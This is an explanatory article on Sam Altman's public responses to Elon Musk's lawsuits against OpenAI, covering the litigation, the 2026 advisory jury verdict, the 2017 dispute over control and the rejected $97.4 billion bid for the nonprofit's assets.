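# Sam Altman's public responses to Elon Musk's lawsuits against OpenAI

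## The lawsuits Altman was answering

Elon Musk was one of the founders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and one of its first donors. He has been suing it since February 2024. His central complaint is that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, turned an organisation that donors had funded as a charity into a business. Altman has responded in posts on X, in interviews, in messages to staff and under oath. He broadly argues that Musk wanted to control OpenAI, did not get his way and now wants to slow down a competitor, and that OpenAI has kept its mission and built a very large charity. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late. That ended his main case at trial, but no court has decided which of the two men is right about the history.

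### Founding and falling-out

The founders set up OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, partly as a counterweight to DeepMind, Google's AI lab. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes messages, later shown to the jury, in which Altman asked Musk for $30 million over five years. Musk wanted to discuss governance first, because he did not want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". Some weeks later Altman wrote to him about a "pure play" nonprofit that would develop AI safely and distribute it widely. Much of the legal argument was about how to interpret exchanges like this one. Musk's lawyers treated the money as a conditional gift. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, told the jury that the money came without conditions, so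 Musk had no charitable trust to enforce.

Musk's earlier filings claimed he had given OpenAI more than $44 million in cash over five years, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025). By the trial, the figure in use was $38 million.

By 2017 the founders had concluded they needed a for-profit arm to raise enough money, and they fell out over who would control it. Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI created the for-profit arm in 2019, and Microsoft invested $13 billion between then and 2023. In March 2023 Musk started his own AI company, xAI.

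### The two suits of 2024 and how the claims narrowed

Musk first sued on 29 February 2024 in a state court in San Francisco, accusing OpenAI and Altman of breaking the company's founding agreement. He withdrew that suit voluntarily, according to AI Law Wiki's online entry *Musk v Altman et al*, which dates the suit a year too early. On 5 August 2024 he filed a second suit, Musk v. Altman, in federal court in Northern California, and it went to trial.

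The lawsuit later shrank, but in November 2024 Musk expanded it to 26 claims, adding Microsoft as a defendant and xAI as a plaintiff. He also asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit company or transferring major assets during the case. She refused on 4 March 2025. Her reasoning on the main claim is one of the few places where a judge weighed the substance of the case. She wrote that the early emails between Musk and Altman were "highly suggestive", but that it was a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust at all. She also saw evidence that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. Because the public had a stake in the answer, she offered an early trial on that claim.

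OpenAI filed counterclaims against Musk in April 2025. The Hill's *Judge rejects Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI harassment claims* quotes their accusation of a "years-long harassment campaign". The counterclaims rest on narrower legal grounds, namely unfair competition under California law and interference with OpenAI's business relations through Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the nonprofit's assets, which OpenAI called a sham. In August 2025 Gonzalez Rogers allowed the counterclaims to proceed and dismissed Musk's racketeering claims, as Swift (2025) reported for the legal news service MLex.

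In January 2026 the judge refused to end the case without a trial. Four of Musk's claims against OpenAI survived, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026): fraud, constructive fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust. On the Friday before jury selection, Musk dropped both fraud claims. *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026) reports that he wanted to "streamline" the case. The fraud claims would have most directly asked the jury to decide whether Altman had lied to Musk.

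Two claims remained. Breach of charitable trust means that someone used assets given for a charitable purpose for something else. Unjust enrichment means that someone gained unfairly at another's expense and should give the gain back. On the strength of these Musk asked for a great deal:

- a payment into OpenAI's charitable arm, which Mekelburg and Burnson put at up to $134 billion before the trial and other reports at up to $150 billion by its end;
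- a court order undoing the for-profit structure, which OpenAI had recast in October 2025;
- the removal of Altman and Brockman from their posts.

Musk did not specify until April 2026 that the money should go to the charity. OpenAI complained to the judge that his proposed remedies, coming so close to trial, were a "legal ambush."

### The verdict of 18 May 2026

The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026 with a nine-member advisory jury, whose verdict did not bind the judge. She had already told the parties in *Pretrial Order No. 1* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that the jurors would address whether Musk had filed each claim in time.

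That question concerns the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim. OpenAI twice asked Gonzalez Rogers to dismiss the case on this ground before trial. She declined both times because the two sides disputed the facts, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains. OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit arm dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least not known to him, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the caps on investors' profits.

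According to FindLaw, Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He filed on 5 August 2024, so the first claim was too late if he knew of the alleged wrong before 5 August 2021, and the second if he knew before 5 August 2022. Musk said he realised only in late 2022 what Altman and Brockman had done. Both claims would then have been in time, the second by only a few months. OpenAI offered evidence that he knew by 2021. Once the jurors accepted an early date for the first claim, they could hardly find the second in time, because its cutoff was a year later.

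The jury began deliberating at 8:30 on the morning of 18 May. At 10:23, the clerk handed Judge Gonzalez Rogers a note while she was hearing testimony on remedies from Musk's damages expert. The verdict form had eight questions. According to Exlitem, the jurors answered "yes" to Questions 1 and 3, finding each claim too late, and the form then told them to skip the rest. They therefore did not decide whether Altman and Brockman were liable on the substance, whether Microsoft had helped them, or whether Musk's own conduct should have disqualified him (OpenAI had accused him of poaching its staff for a rival business). Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding as the court's own and dismissed the claims from the bench, including the one against Microsoft. She said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury, and that a brief written ruling would follow.

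Both sides then overstated the verdict. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, told reporters that it was "a substantive one" and that the jury had found Musk was sitting on his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor. But the verdict form had no question about why Musk had waited. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality", which is a fair if ungracious account of the legal ground, and added that Altman and Brockman had without question enriched themselves "by stealing a charity". The jury made no finding on that claim or on whether Altman had betrayed a charitable purpose. The verdict does count against Musk on one point of fact, since the nine jurors unanimously rejected his account of when he found out.

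### The appeal, the counterclaims and the xAI suits

Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, but the judge suggested that he would find it hard. Goldman (2026) notes in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the date a deadline ran out is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. The jury was advisory, which complicates the appeal a little. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, says in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, so the Ninth Circuit would review the judge's own decision to adopt it.

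Press coverage does not make clear whether Musk has filed a notice of appeal in this case. A losing party in federal court normally has to wait for a final judgment on every claim before appealing, and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending after the trial. Musk answered them in August 2026, responding to 127 allegations. MLex's *Musk replies to Altman's US counterclaims about OpenAI breakup, other disputes* (2026) reports that he denied being "incensed" when he left the board in 2018 and accused OpenAI of inequitable conduct. His answer is the latest reported step, so a court could still hear the argument over his motives.

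Musk's companies have brought two further suits, neither of which concerns the charity. In one, xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining its trade secrets through engineers it had hired away. San Francisco judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in June 2026. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that xAI had already rewritten its complaint once and still could not plausibly allege that OpenAI knowingly took or used anything confidential, so Lin gave it no further chance to amend. xAI filed a notice of appeal in July. The other suit is an antitrust case that began in Texas in 2025. X Corp and xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI) claim that Apple and OpenAI conspired to monopolise the market for AI chatbots through the deal that put ChatGPT on the iPhone. Apple settled in September 2026 on undisclosed terms, which OpenAI immediately asked the court to let it see. OpenAI remains a defendant,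 and a jury in Fort Worth will hear the case in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Reuters.

### Who is speaking

In July 2026 OpenAI asked a court to make xAI pay $1 million of its legal fees in the trade-secret case. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, attributes the request to the company. The News International's *Why OpenAI wants $1 million from Elon Musk's xAI amid Apple lawsuit* (2026) attributes it to Altman himself, along with the view that xAI should never have sued. Coverage of the feud often mistakes OpenAI's positions for Altman's, which makes it harder to know what he thinks.

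A court filing on behalf of OpenAI and Altman commits them to a legal position, but lawyers write it to win and choose phrases such as "years-long harassment campaign". Company statements aren't necessarily in Altman's words either. When the judge ordered the case to trial in January 2026, OpenAI called it "baseless" and part of an "ongoing pattern of harassment". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* attributes those words to the company and not to any named person, though Altman presumably agreed with them. Posts on OpenAI's website that he signed with colleagues are somewhat better evidence of his views because he put his name to them, but they show a position that several people could accept and not necessarily his own phrasing.

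Altman's posts on X come closest to his unfiltered voice, but they are short, public and often retorts to Musk, so they tend to show what he wanted an audience to hear that day. As the trial began, the judge asked both camps to stop using social media "to make things worse outside this courtroom", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Lectures Musk, Altman on Trading Social Media Barbs* (2026). Interviews let him answer at more length, and a good interviewer can press him. Messages to staff are also in his own words, but he writes them as an employer who needs to reassure people, and he can expect them to leak.

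Sworn statements carry the most weight, because lying in them is a crime. Altman made them both at trial and in writing. At trial he answered questions in person and faced cross-examination by Musk's lawyers. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly kept both sides from arguing about AI safety, so the testimony covers that part of OpenAI's mission in less detail than money and control. A written declaration gets no cross-examination, and lawyers usually help to draft it. Altman gave one in early 2025, after xAI alleged that he had made investors promise not to fund competitors. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) quotes it. "That claim is false," Altman declared, saying he had not told any investor in the October 2024 funding round that the right to invest depended on such a promise. He added that certain investors with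 continuing access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose that access if they made non-passive investments in competitors. His flat denial covers exactly the allegation as he worded it, and the restriction he acknowledged is milder than the one xAI described but still a restriction on backing rivals.

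## What Altman said about Musk's motives and xAI

Altman has mostly attributed Musk's lawsuits to Musk's motives and character. He has said that Musk wanted personal control of OpenAI, is now trying to hold back a competitor, and is a bully by temperament. The evidence for these claims varies widely in quality. Emails from 2017 largely settle what Musk asked for. His reason for going to court in 2024 has to be inferred, and whether he is a bully is largely a matter of opinion.

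### What Musk asked for in 2017

Altman gave his fullest account on the witness stand on 12 May 2026. When his lawyer asked whether Musk had opposed the plan to create a for-profit company in 2017, he replied, "Quite the opposite," according to Hairsine (2026), in *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*. Altman testified that Musk first asked for 90 percent of the shares. The demand later "softened", but CP24's *Musk ‘wanted 90%’ of OpenAI, Altman says in high-stakes trial* (2026) quotes him as saying that it "always was a majority". According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's 'Hair-Raising' Conditions*, Altman said Musk only wanted to work on companies he "totally controlled". Musk suggested that he would reduce his control over time but would not put that in a contract. Altman said this alarmed him because the founders had started OpenAI partly to keep any one person from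 controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can outperform humans at most work.

Altman also described a conversation about what would happen to OpenAI if Musk died while in control of it. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Altman recalled Musk saying "something like" he hadn't thought about it much, but "maybe I should pass it to my children". Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) summarized this as Musk wanting control to go to his children, which is firmer than the offhand answer Altman described. OpenAI had told a similar story in a blog post four months earlier, so the account was not new when Altman testified, but the company is hardly an independent source.

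Emails and messages from the time support the main point. On 4 September 2017 Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, wrote to Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding between 50 and 60 percent, in a message that OpenAI (2024) later published. Zilis was close to Musk, and KTVU's *Live updates* on the verdict note that she is the mother of four of his children, so she had no obvious reason to make him look grasping. Her message confirms that he wanted a majority stake, but the figure of 90 percent comes from Altman's testimony.

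Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who became OpenAI's chief scientist, warned Musk at the time that his proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Their warning is better evidence than anything Altman said in 2026, because they wrote it years before Musk sued and Sutskever has not been a reliable ally of Altman's since. Sutskever voted to remove Altman as chief executive in 2023 after months of collecting evidence against him.

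Musk acknowledged in testimony that he wanted a majority stake in OpenAI and four of seven board seats, but said his share would have shrunk as OpenAI took on more shareholders. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he compared this to Tesla, where he once had a majority and now holds about 15 percent. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* describes a 12-member board on which Musk would have appointed four members, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had one seat each. The two versions are compatible, since four seats are a majority of seven but only a third of 12. In a 2017 email, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that "this will change quickly" once the board had 12 to 16 members, NBC Bay Area reports.

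The two men therefore disagree about less than their rhetoric suggests. Both say Musk would have started out in control, but they differ on whether he would have given it up. With most of the shares and most of the first board seats, he could probably have delayed the appointments that would dilute his control. That makes his refusal to sign anything the most telling part of Altman's testimony, because someone who expected to lose control soon would give up little by promising to do so. Musk may have had a personal reason for refusing. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) says he told his co-founders he had been burned before by not having full control.

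Altman's testimony leaves out how far the same co-founders distrusted him. During the 2017 talks, Brockman and Sutskever also wrote to him, "We don't understand why the CEO title is so important to you," and asked how AGI connected to his political goals. Altman explained in court that he had been thinking of running for governor, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Zilis's note that Altman "admitted that he lost a lot of trust with Greg and Ilya". Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, used this at trial, pointing out that Altman sits on the board that chooses the chief executive and asking whether he would ever fire himself. "I have no current plans to do so," Altman answered, according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty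 in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026).

In private notes from November 2017, Brockman wrote of Musk that "the true answer is that we want him out". He also expected Musk to say, "correctly", that they had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit without him. OpenAI published longer extracts for context and argued that nobody deceived Musk, because Brockman and Sutskever never accepted his terms for staying a nonprofit. In the same notes, Altman says he would like Musk to stay on the board and "not go to war". He also tells the other two that they should work out a for-profit if they would be unhappy in a nonprofit. Yet *Sam Altman takes the stand in trial that could determine OpenAI's future* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) quotes a 2017 email in which Altman assured Musk that he was still "enthusiastic about the non profit structure!" Altman and his colleagues did refuse to let one man control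 AGI, but they may still have been less than open with Musk about what they wanted instead, as he complains.

### Tesla and Musk's departure

Musk proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla in late 2017 and again in early 2018. In an email that OpenAI (2025) quoted in its counterclaims, he wrote that Tesla was "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google". The other founders declined, and Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. Altman testified that Musk had lost confidence in OpenAI and "didn't want to be associated with something he couldn't control."

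As evidence, Altman cited an email in which Musk gave OpenAI a zero percent chance of mattering against rivals such as Google's DeepMind. He said the words had "burned into my memory". But Musk sent that email in December 2018, according to Quartz (2026), ten months after he had left the board. It shows his low opinion of OpenAI's prospects by then, but not why he resigned. A message from early 2018, in which Musk said OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", fits Altman's explanation better.

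Musk says he had lost confidence that Altman would keep OpenAI a nonprofit. There is some support for this. In September 2017 he told his co-founders either to go off on their own or to "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding them until they committed to staying. But OpenAI says the commitment he wanted included two more board seats for himself. Concern for the nonprofit also makes it hard to explain why he would propose Tesla, a listed carmaker, as its new home.

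Altman told the court that he felt Musk had abandoned OpenAI. "We were, kind of, left for dead," he said. People at the company wondered how they would raise money and whether Musk would take revenge. Altman was also "annoyed" about Tesla's rival AI effort. But he called Musk's departure a "morale boost", because Musk had upset key researchers by wanting them ranked by their accomplishments.

Altman also played down Musk's funding, saying it made up 28 percent of the nonprofit's total from 2015 to 2020. Musk had told him in a text that he "provided almost all the funding", and according to Brockman's 2017 notes, Musk complained that he accounted for 70 percent of the cash contributions. Both percentages can be roughly right, because Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and Altman's figure covers three more years of funding from other people.

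### The claim that Musk is suing a competitor

Altman hinted at this motive from the start, but gently. Just after Musk filed his first suit, Altman told staff that Musk was a hero of his and that he missed the person who had competed by building better technology. *OpenAI ‘categorically disagrees’ with Elon Musk’s lawsuit against it* (Metz, 2024) describes this message and a separate, blunter memo in which Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, suggested that the suit might come from Musk's "regrets about not being involved". Days later, Altman and his colleagues published a joint post saying they were "sad that it's come to this" with a man they had admired. The post, covered in *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024), noted that Musk had started a competitor and then sued. It also said that Musk had wanted either a merger with Tesla or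 full control, an account Altman later repeated under oath.

Altman was more direct in December 2024, when he told the Free Press, an online news outlet, "Fundamentally, this is about OpenAI doing really well." He added that Musk cares about doing well himself.

Early in 2025 Altman faced the same charge of hindering a rival and denied it in his sworn declaration about OpenAI's investors. *Sam Altman Calls Musk's Claim Of Ban On Rivals 'False'* (Foretek, 2025) describes the alleged ban on funding competitors as the key claim in Musk's injunction request. Altman did acknowledge a milder restriction, which is understandable but shows that OpenAI was also thinking about its rivals' access to capital.

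OpenAI's lawyers made the full argument about motive in the counterclaims of April 2025. The claimants are three OpenAI entities, and Altman is not one of them, so phrases such as "Musk could not abide it" are not his. The lawyers relied heavily on the order of events in 2023:

- Musk incorporated xAI in March without announcing it.
- Days later he backed a call for a six-month pause on AI more advanced than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released.
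- A few weeks after that, his lawyer asked for OpenAI's confidential documents, presenting him as a concerned former donor and director.
- He announced xAI publicly on 12 July.

If this chronology is right, Musk was asking for a competitor's internal papers without saying he was one, which is hard to explain innocently. His support for the pause is weaker evidence. A pause would have helped xAI catch up, as the lawyers argued, but Musk had been warning about advanced AI for years and could have been sincere.

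In August 2025 Musk accused Apple of favouring ChatGPT in its App Store rankings and threatened legal action. Before the lawsuit was filed, Altman replied on X that this was "a remarkable claim", given what he had heard about Musk manipulating X to help his own companies and harm competitors. The retort was effective, but it rested on hearsay and had little to do with how Apple ranks apps.

At trial, Musk repeatedly said that you can't just steal a charity. Altman agreed that nobody could steal one, "but Mr. Musk did try to kill it." *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that he pointed to the launch of xAI, attempts to poach OpenAI's staff and what he called "business interference". He also attributed Musk's behaviour to "jealousy" as OpenAI became more successful. Jealousy is a different motive from commercial advantage, though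 a person can have both. Altman could speak at first hand about the poaching and the rival company, but he was guessing about Musk's feelings.

Musk was making the core of his complaint before xAI existed, so rivalry with xAI cannot be where it came from. In 2022, when reports emerged that Microsoft might invest more in OpenAI, Musk texted Altman that the situation felt like "a bait and switch". Altman replied, "I agree this feels bad," and mentioned that OpenAI had earlier offered Musk shares. Altman told the court that he was only trying to calm Musk down, which is plausible. Rivalry may still help explain why Musk took the complaint to court and pursued it so hard.

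Musk defends his motives by saying that he sought no damages for himself, as the money would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit. This helps his case somewhat, but he specified it only shortly before the trial, and xAI stood to gain from his other demands whoever received the money. Removing Altman and Brockman and undoing the for-profit structure would have thrown OpenAI, xAI's main rival, into confusion and made it much harder for the company to raise capital.

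Even if Altman is right about Musk's motives, that would not answer the lawsuit, because whether OpenAI breached a charitable trust depends on the terms on which Musk gave his money and on what the company did with its assets. His motives do matter to OpenAI's counterclaims and to how far to believe his testimony where no document supports it. The jury rejected Musk's claims because he filed them too late, so it did not need to decide what his motives were.

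### From "hero" to "bully"

Altman's opinion of Musk was mixed even before any lawsuit. In March 2023 he called Musk a "jerk" who nevertheless cared about the future of humanity (Prakash, 2023). That September he repeated the insult but credited Musk with being a "talent magnet" for the young OpenAI (Mollman, 2023). In December he blamed the falling-out on "disagreement, mistrust, egos" and compared it to the bitter fights inside religious sects (Fortune, 2023). That explanation spread the blame, but after Musk sued, Altman put much more of it on him.

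*Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a 'bully' who enjoys getting into fights* (Lake, 2024) quotes a December 2024 Free Press interview in which Altman acknowledged that Musk "did a lot to help OpenAI in the early days" and then called him "clearly a bully" who likes to fight. Altman listed Jeff Bezos, Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg as earlier targets. At this stage he treated Musk's habit of picking fights as a reason not to worry much. He called the feud "a little bit of a sideshow" and said OpenAI did not "throw tomatoes back and forth on Twitter". He defended Musk on one point, saying he did not expect him to use his influence with Donald Trump, then the president-elect, to punish OpenAI.

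Within two months, after Musk bid for the nonprofit's assets, Altman was speculating in public about Musk's insecurity. In court he sounded more hurt than angry. According to *What did Sam Altman say at the Elon Musk OpenAI trial* (Desmarais, 2026), he said he was still "grateful" to Musk, whom he had "respected hugely", and that it was "extremely painful" to have someone he admired so much keep attacking the company. Bitterness would not have helped him with the jury, but his gratitude wasn't new. In 2023 and 2024 he had credited Musk with helping to start OpenAI. He had also consistently said that Musk wanted control, left without getting it and came back as a rival.

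Altman's restraint on social media did not last. In July 2026, two months after the verdict, Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets and Musk posted "Scam Altman strikes again". Altman replied, "homeboy, you're the one selling public market investors on short-term space datacenters" (PYMNTS, *Musk and Altman Sling Scam Accusations Following Apple Lawsuit*, 2026). He meant SpaceX's plans to put data centres in orbit, which he had doubted before. His reply did not address Apple's allegations. Musk answered that Altman could come and see the data centres if his parole officer approved.

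By October, Altman was justifying hitting back at Musk, telling Vanity Fair that now and then "you got to punch a bully back in the nose", as quoted by Welch (2026) in *Sam Altman Says Elon Musk Is a ‘Bully’*. In his view, Musk, like many bullies, respects only people who fight back, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Says Elon Musk Is a 'Bully' Who Only Respects People* (2026). Altman would not call himself a saint, but he doubted that he, rather than Musk, deserved the criticism, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼：马斯克是霸凌者 得敢于还击他* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider's coverage.

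In the same interview, Altman said he would "of course" work with Musk, at a time when worries about AI safety were growing and he wanted the leading companies to cooperate. He argued that anyone who hoped the two would work together should be glad that he sometimes hit back. This argument is convenient for Altman because it presents his insults as helping AI safety. By then, the leaders of OpenAI and SpaceXAI had signed an agreement promoted by the White House on voluntary safety measures, so the companies could cooperate to some extent even while their chief executives kept insulting each other.

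## How Altman answered the February 2025 bid

On 10 February 2025, a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the OpenAI nonprofit. Altman refused the same day with a joke, and the next day he told several interviewers in Paris that OpenAI was not for sale. He had good grounds for refusing, and for doubting that Musk's main aim was to buy the company. But OpenAI was then planning to free its for-profit arm from the nonprofit's control, and Altman's replies did not address how much the nonprofit should receive for giving up that control.

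### What Musk's group offered

Marc Toberoff, Musk's lawyer, sent the offer to OpenAI's ten directors, including Altman. Toberoff (2025) wrote on behalf of xAI and investment firms that included Baron Capital, Valor and Atreides. They proposed to buy all the assets of OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit, for about $97.375 billion, and expected to pay entirely in cash. Those assets were valuable because the nonprofit held an interest in the business that makes ChatGPT and controlled it.

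The offer was a letter of intent, which committed the buyers to very little. They could withdraw if, in their sole judgment, an inspection of OpenAI's finances and legal affairs was unsatisfactory. The final price depended on negotiation, and the offer lapsed on 10 May. Toberoff wrote that the deal did not depend on borrowed money, but he did not say where the cash would come from. He also asked for access to OpenAI's books, records and staff. Buyers normally need this access, but it would also have helped xAI compete with OpenAI.

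Six days earlier, Judge Gonzalez Rogers had heard Musk's request to block OpenAI's restructuring but had not yet ruled. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. *Elon Musk's $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI could cause problems* (Nolan, 2025) explains that the new company would run the business, while the nonprofit would own a stake in it and do charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

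Musk said it was time for OpenAI to become the "open-source, safety-focused force for good" it had once been. Toberoff said the buyers wanted to turn it back into a nonprofit research lab, according to *Elon Musk-led group proposes buying OpenAI for $97.4 billion* (O'Brien, 2025). The Wall Street Journal reported that xAI, a for-profit company, might merge with OpenAI after a deal, according to BusinessWorld's *Musk-led group makes $97.4 billion bid for control of OpenAI*. That possibility is hard to reconcile with the buyers' stated aim.

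### From the X post to the board's vote

Altman first answered on X, formerly Twitter, which Musk had bought for $44 billion in 2022. "No thank you," he wrote, "but we will buy twitter for $9.74 billion if you want." The figure was a tenth of Musk's offer and less than a quarter of what Musk had paid for Twitter. Altman was mocking how badly that purchase had gone, but he did not address what the nonprofit's assets were worth. Musk replied, "Swindler", and later added, "Never a dull moment on X," according to Fox Business' *Altman says Musk 'trying to slow us down,' OpenAI not for sale*.

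Altman also told his staff that Monday that the board intended to make clear it had no interest in the "supposed bid". Deccan Herald's *'Will buy Twitter for $9.74 billion'* (2025) relays this from The Information, the technology news site that obtained the message. Nolan adds that Altman said the offer was not in the interest of OpenAI's mission. Altman may well have spoken to the other directors by Monday, but he was telling employees the outcome before the board voted on Friday.

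Altman was more careful the next morning in Paris, where he was attending an international AI summit. When Sky News asked about the offer, he said "the board will decide what to do there", and then, "The company is not for sale, neither is the mission." He repeated the joke, saying OpenAI was "happy to buy Twitter though", according to LBC's *Sam Altman reiterates OpenAI ‘not for sale’ after Elon Musk-led bid* (2025). Nolan also reports that he told Sky that Musk was not a "serious person", but Sky's own write-up does not include the remark.

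Altman gave his longest answer to Bloomberg Television. In Bloomberg's own report of the interview, carried by Advisor Perspectives as *OpenAI's Altman Says Musk 'Probably Just Trying to Slow Us Down'* (2025), he said he wished Musk "would just compete by building a better product" and complained of "many, many lawsuits". Entrepreneur reports that the interviewer asked whether the bid came from insecurity about xAI's technology. Altman replied that Musk's whole life was probably "from a position of insecurity", that he felt for him, and that he did not think Musk was a happy person. His reply turned a question about Musk's company into a personal insult presented as sympathy.

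When CNBC asked Altman how seriously he took Musk's bid, he said, "Not particularly." He guessed that Musk wanted to slow down a competitor and catch up, but added, "I don't really know" (reposted by Times of Ahmedabad, 2025). He sounded more certain when talking to Axios, accusing Musk of "total disregard for the mission" and of trying to buy what he could not beat, as quoted in the BBC's *'We are not for sale,' ChatGPT boss says after Musk bid*.

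On Wednesday 12 February, Musk's lawyers told the court he would withdraw the offer if the board preserved the charity's mission and took the "for sale" sign off its assets by halting the conversion, according to PYMNTS's *Musk Pledges to Withdraw OpenAI Bid if Company Remains Nonprofit*. If the assets did go on sale, they argued, the charity should receive what an "arms-length buyer", one with no ties to the seller, would pay. Kowatek's *Elon Musk will withdraw bid for OpenAI’s nonprofit if its board agrees* reports that they called the offer "serious". The condition helps Altman's case a little, because someone whose main aim was to own OpenAI would not normally offer to withdraw if it stayed as it was. But it also fits Musk's existing demand in court that OpenAI not convert at all.

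The board unanimously rejected the offer on 14 February. Bret Taylor, its chairman, called it Musk's "latest attempt to disrupt his competition" (Ghaffary and Metz, 2025, *‘OpenAI is not for sale’*). Taylor had particular reason to be wary because he had chaired Twitter's board in 2022, when Musk made an unsolicited offer, tried to back out and agreed to go ahead only after Twitter sued him. That history could support either side, since Musk was erratic but did end up paying.

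### Why a rejected offer still mattered

Several reports compared the $97.4 billion bid with the $157 billion at which investors had valued OpenAI in October 2024, and the BBC called the offer "much lower". The comparison is a little misleading because the $157 billion covered the whole business, including the interests of Microsoft, other investors and employees, whereas Musk's group was bidding for what belonged to the nonprofit. If the business was worth $157 billion, the offer came to 62 percent of its value. OpenAI was also discussing a funding round led by SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, at a valuation of $300 billion including the new money, and the offer was about a third of that. These percentages are rough because the price also covered control and OpenAI's investors held capped rights to profits instead of ordinary shares.

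The nonprofit was about to exchange its position for a stake in the new company. OpenAI had said it would compensate the nonprofit in equity, but someone had to decide how much. Nolan writes that Musk's offer was reportedly much higher than what Altman planned to pay, but does not give Altman's figure. To match Musk's price in shares, OpenAI would have had to give the nonprofit a majority of the company at the old valuation, or about a third at the new one.

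Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on philanthropy and nonprofits at the UCLA law school, told Reuters that the bid "sets a marker for the valuation of the nonprofit's economic interests". She said OpenAI would have to justify settling on less. It would mainly have to convince the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states and were already talking to OpenAI about its plans. Nolan notes that California could block the deal if it thought the nonprofit was getting too little. A larger stake for the nonprofit would leave less for everyone else, so the benchmark was also a problem for OpenAI's investors.

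Toberoff had already sought a market price for OpenAI's assets. The Financial Times article *Musk calls on California and Delaware to force auction of OpenAI stake* describes a letter in which he asked the two states' attorneys general to make OpenAI hold an open auction. A person familiar with OpenAI's thinking told the newspaper that no auction was planned and that Musk's camp simply wanted "more chaos". Without an auction, a public bid was another way to put a price on the assets.

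The weight the offer price deserved depends on whether the buyers would really have paid it. Reuters put Musk's Tesla shares at roughly $165 billion, but he would have had to sell some of them or borrow against them, and his purchase of Twitter had probably left banks less willing to lend. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thought the bid's investors were credible enough that OpenAI might not be able to ignore it. But the buyers had not inspected the business, and they had kept the right to change the price after doing so. A regulator could reasonably have treated the offer as a reason to ask questions, but not as proof of what the nonprofit was worth.

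### Whether "not for sale" was an answer

"Not for sale" was a sound reply to Musk. The directors of an ordinary company may be pressed to take the best price for its shareholders, but a charity has no shareholders, and its directors must serve its purpose. OpenAI's purpose was to make sure AGI benefits humanity, so the board could turn down any sum if it believed Musk's ownership would harm that purpose. Andrew Nussbaum, a lawyer for the board, made this argument before the vote, saying it was "not up to a competitor" to decide what was best for the mission. This is a strong argument, given that the leading bidder was a rival AI company.

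But under the plan OpenAI was pursuing, the nonprofit would also have given up control of a very valuable business, to a company whose other owners were investors and employees, many of them already involved with OpenAI. Refusing an outside buyer does not settle what insiders should pay for the assets. Price matters more in a deal with insiders, because no rival buyer is pushing it up and some of the people arranging the deal may gain if it stays low. Robert Bartlett, a professor at Stanford Law School, told Bloomberg that the board was on "perfectly solid footing to say no to Musk's bid", but that it could not ignore what the bid meant for valuing the nonprofit's assets.

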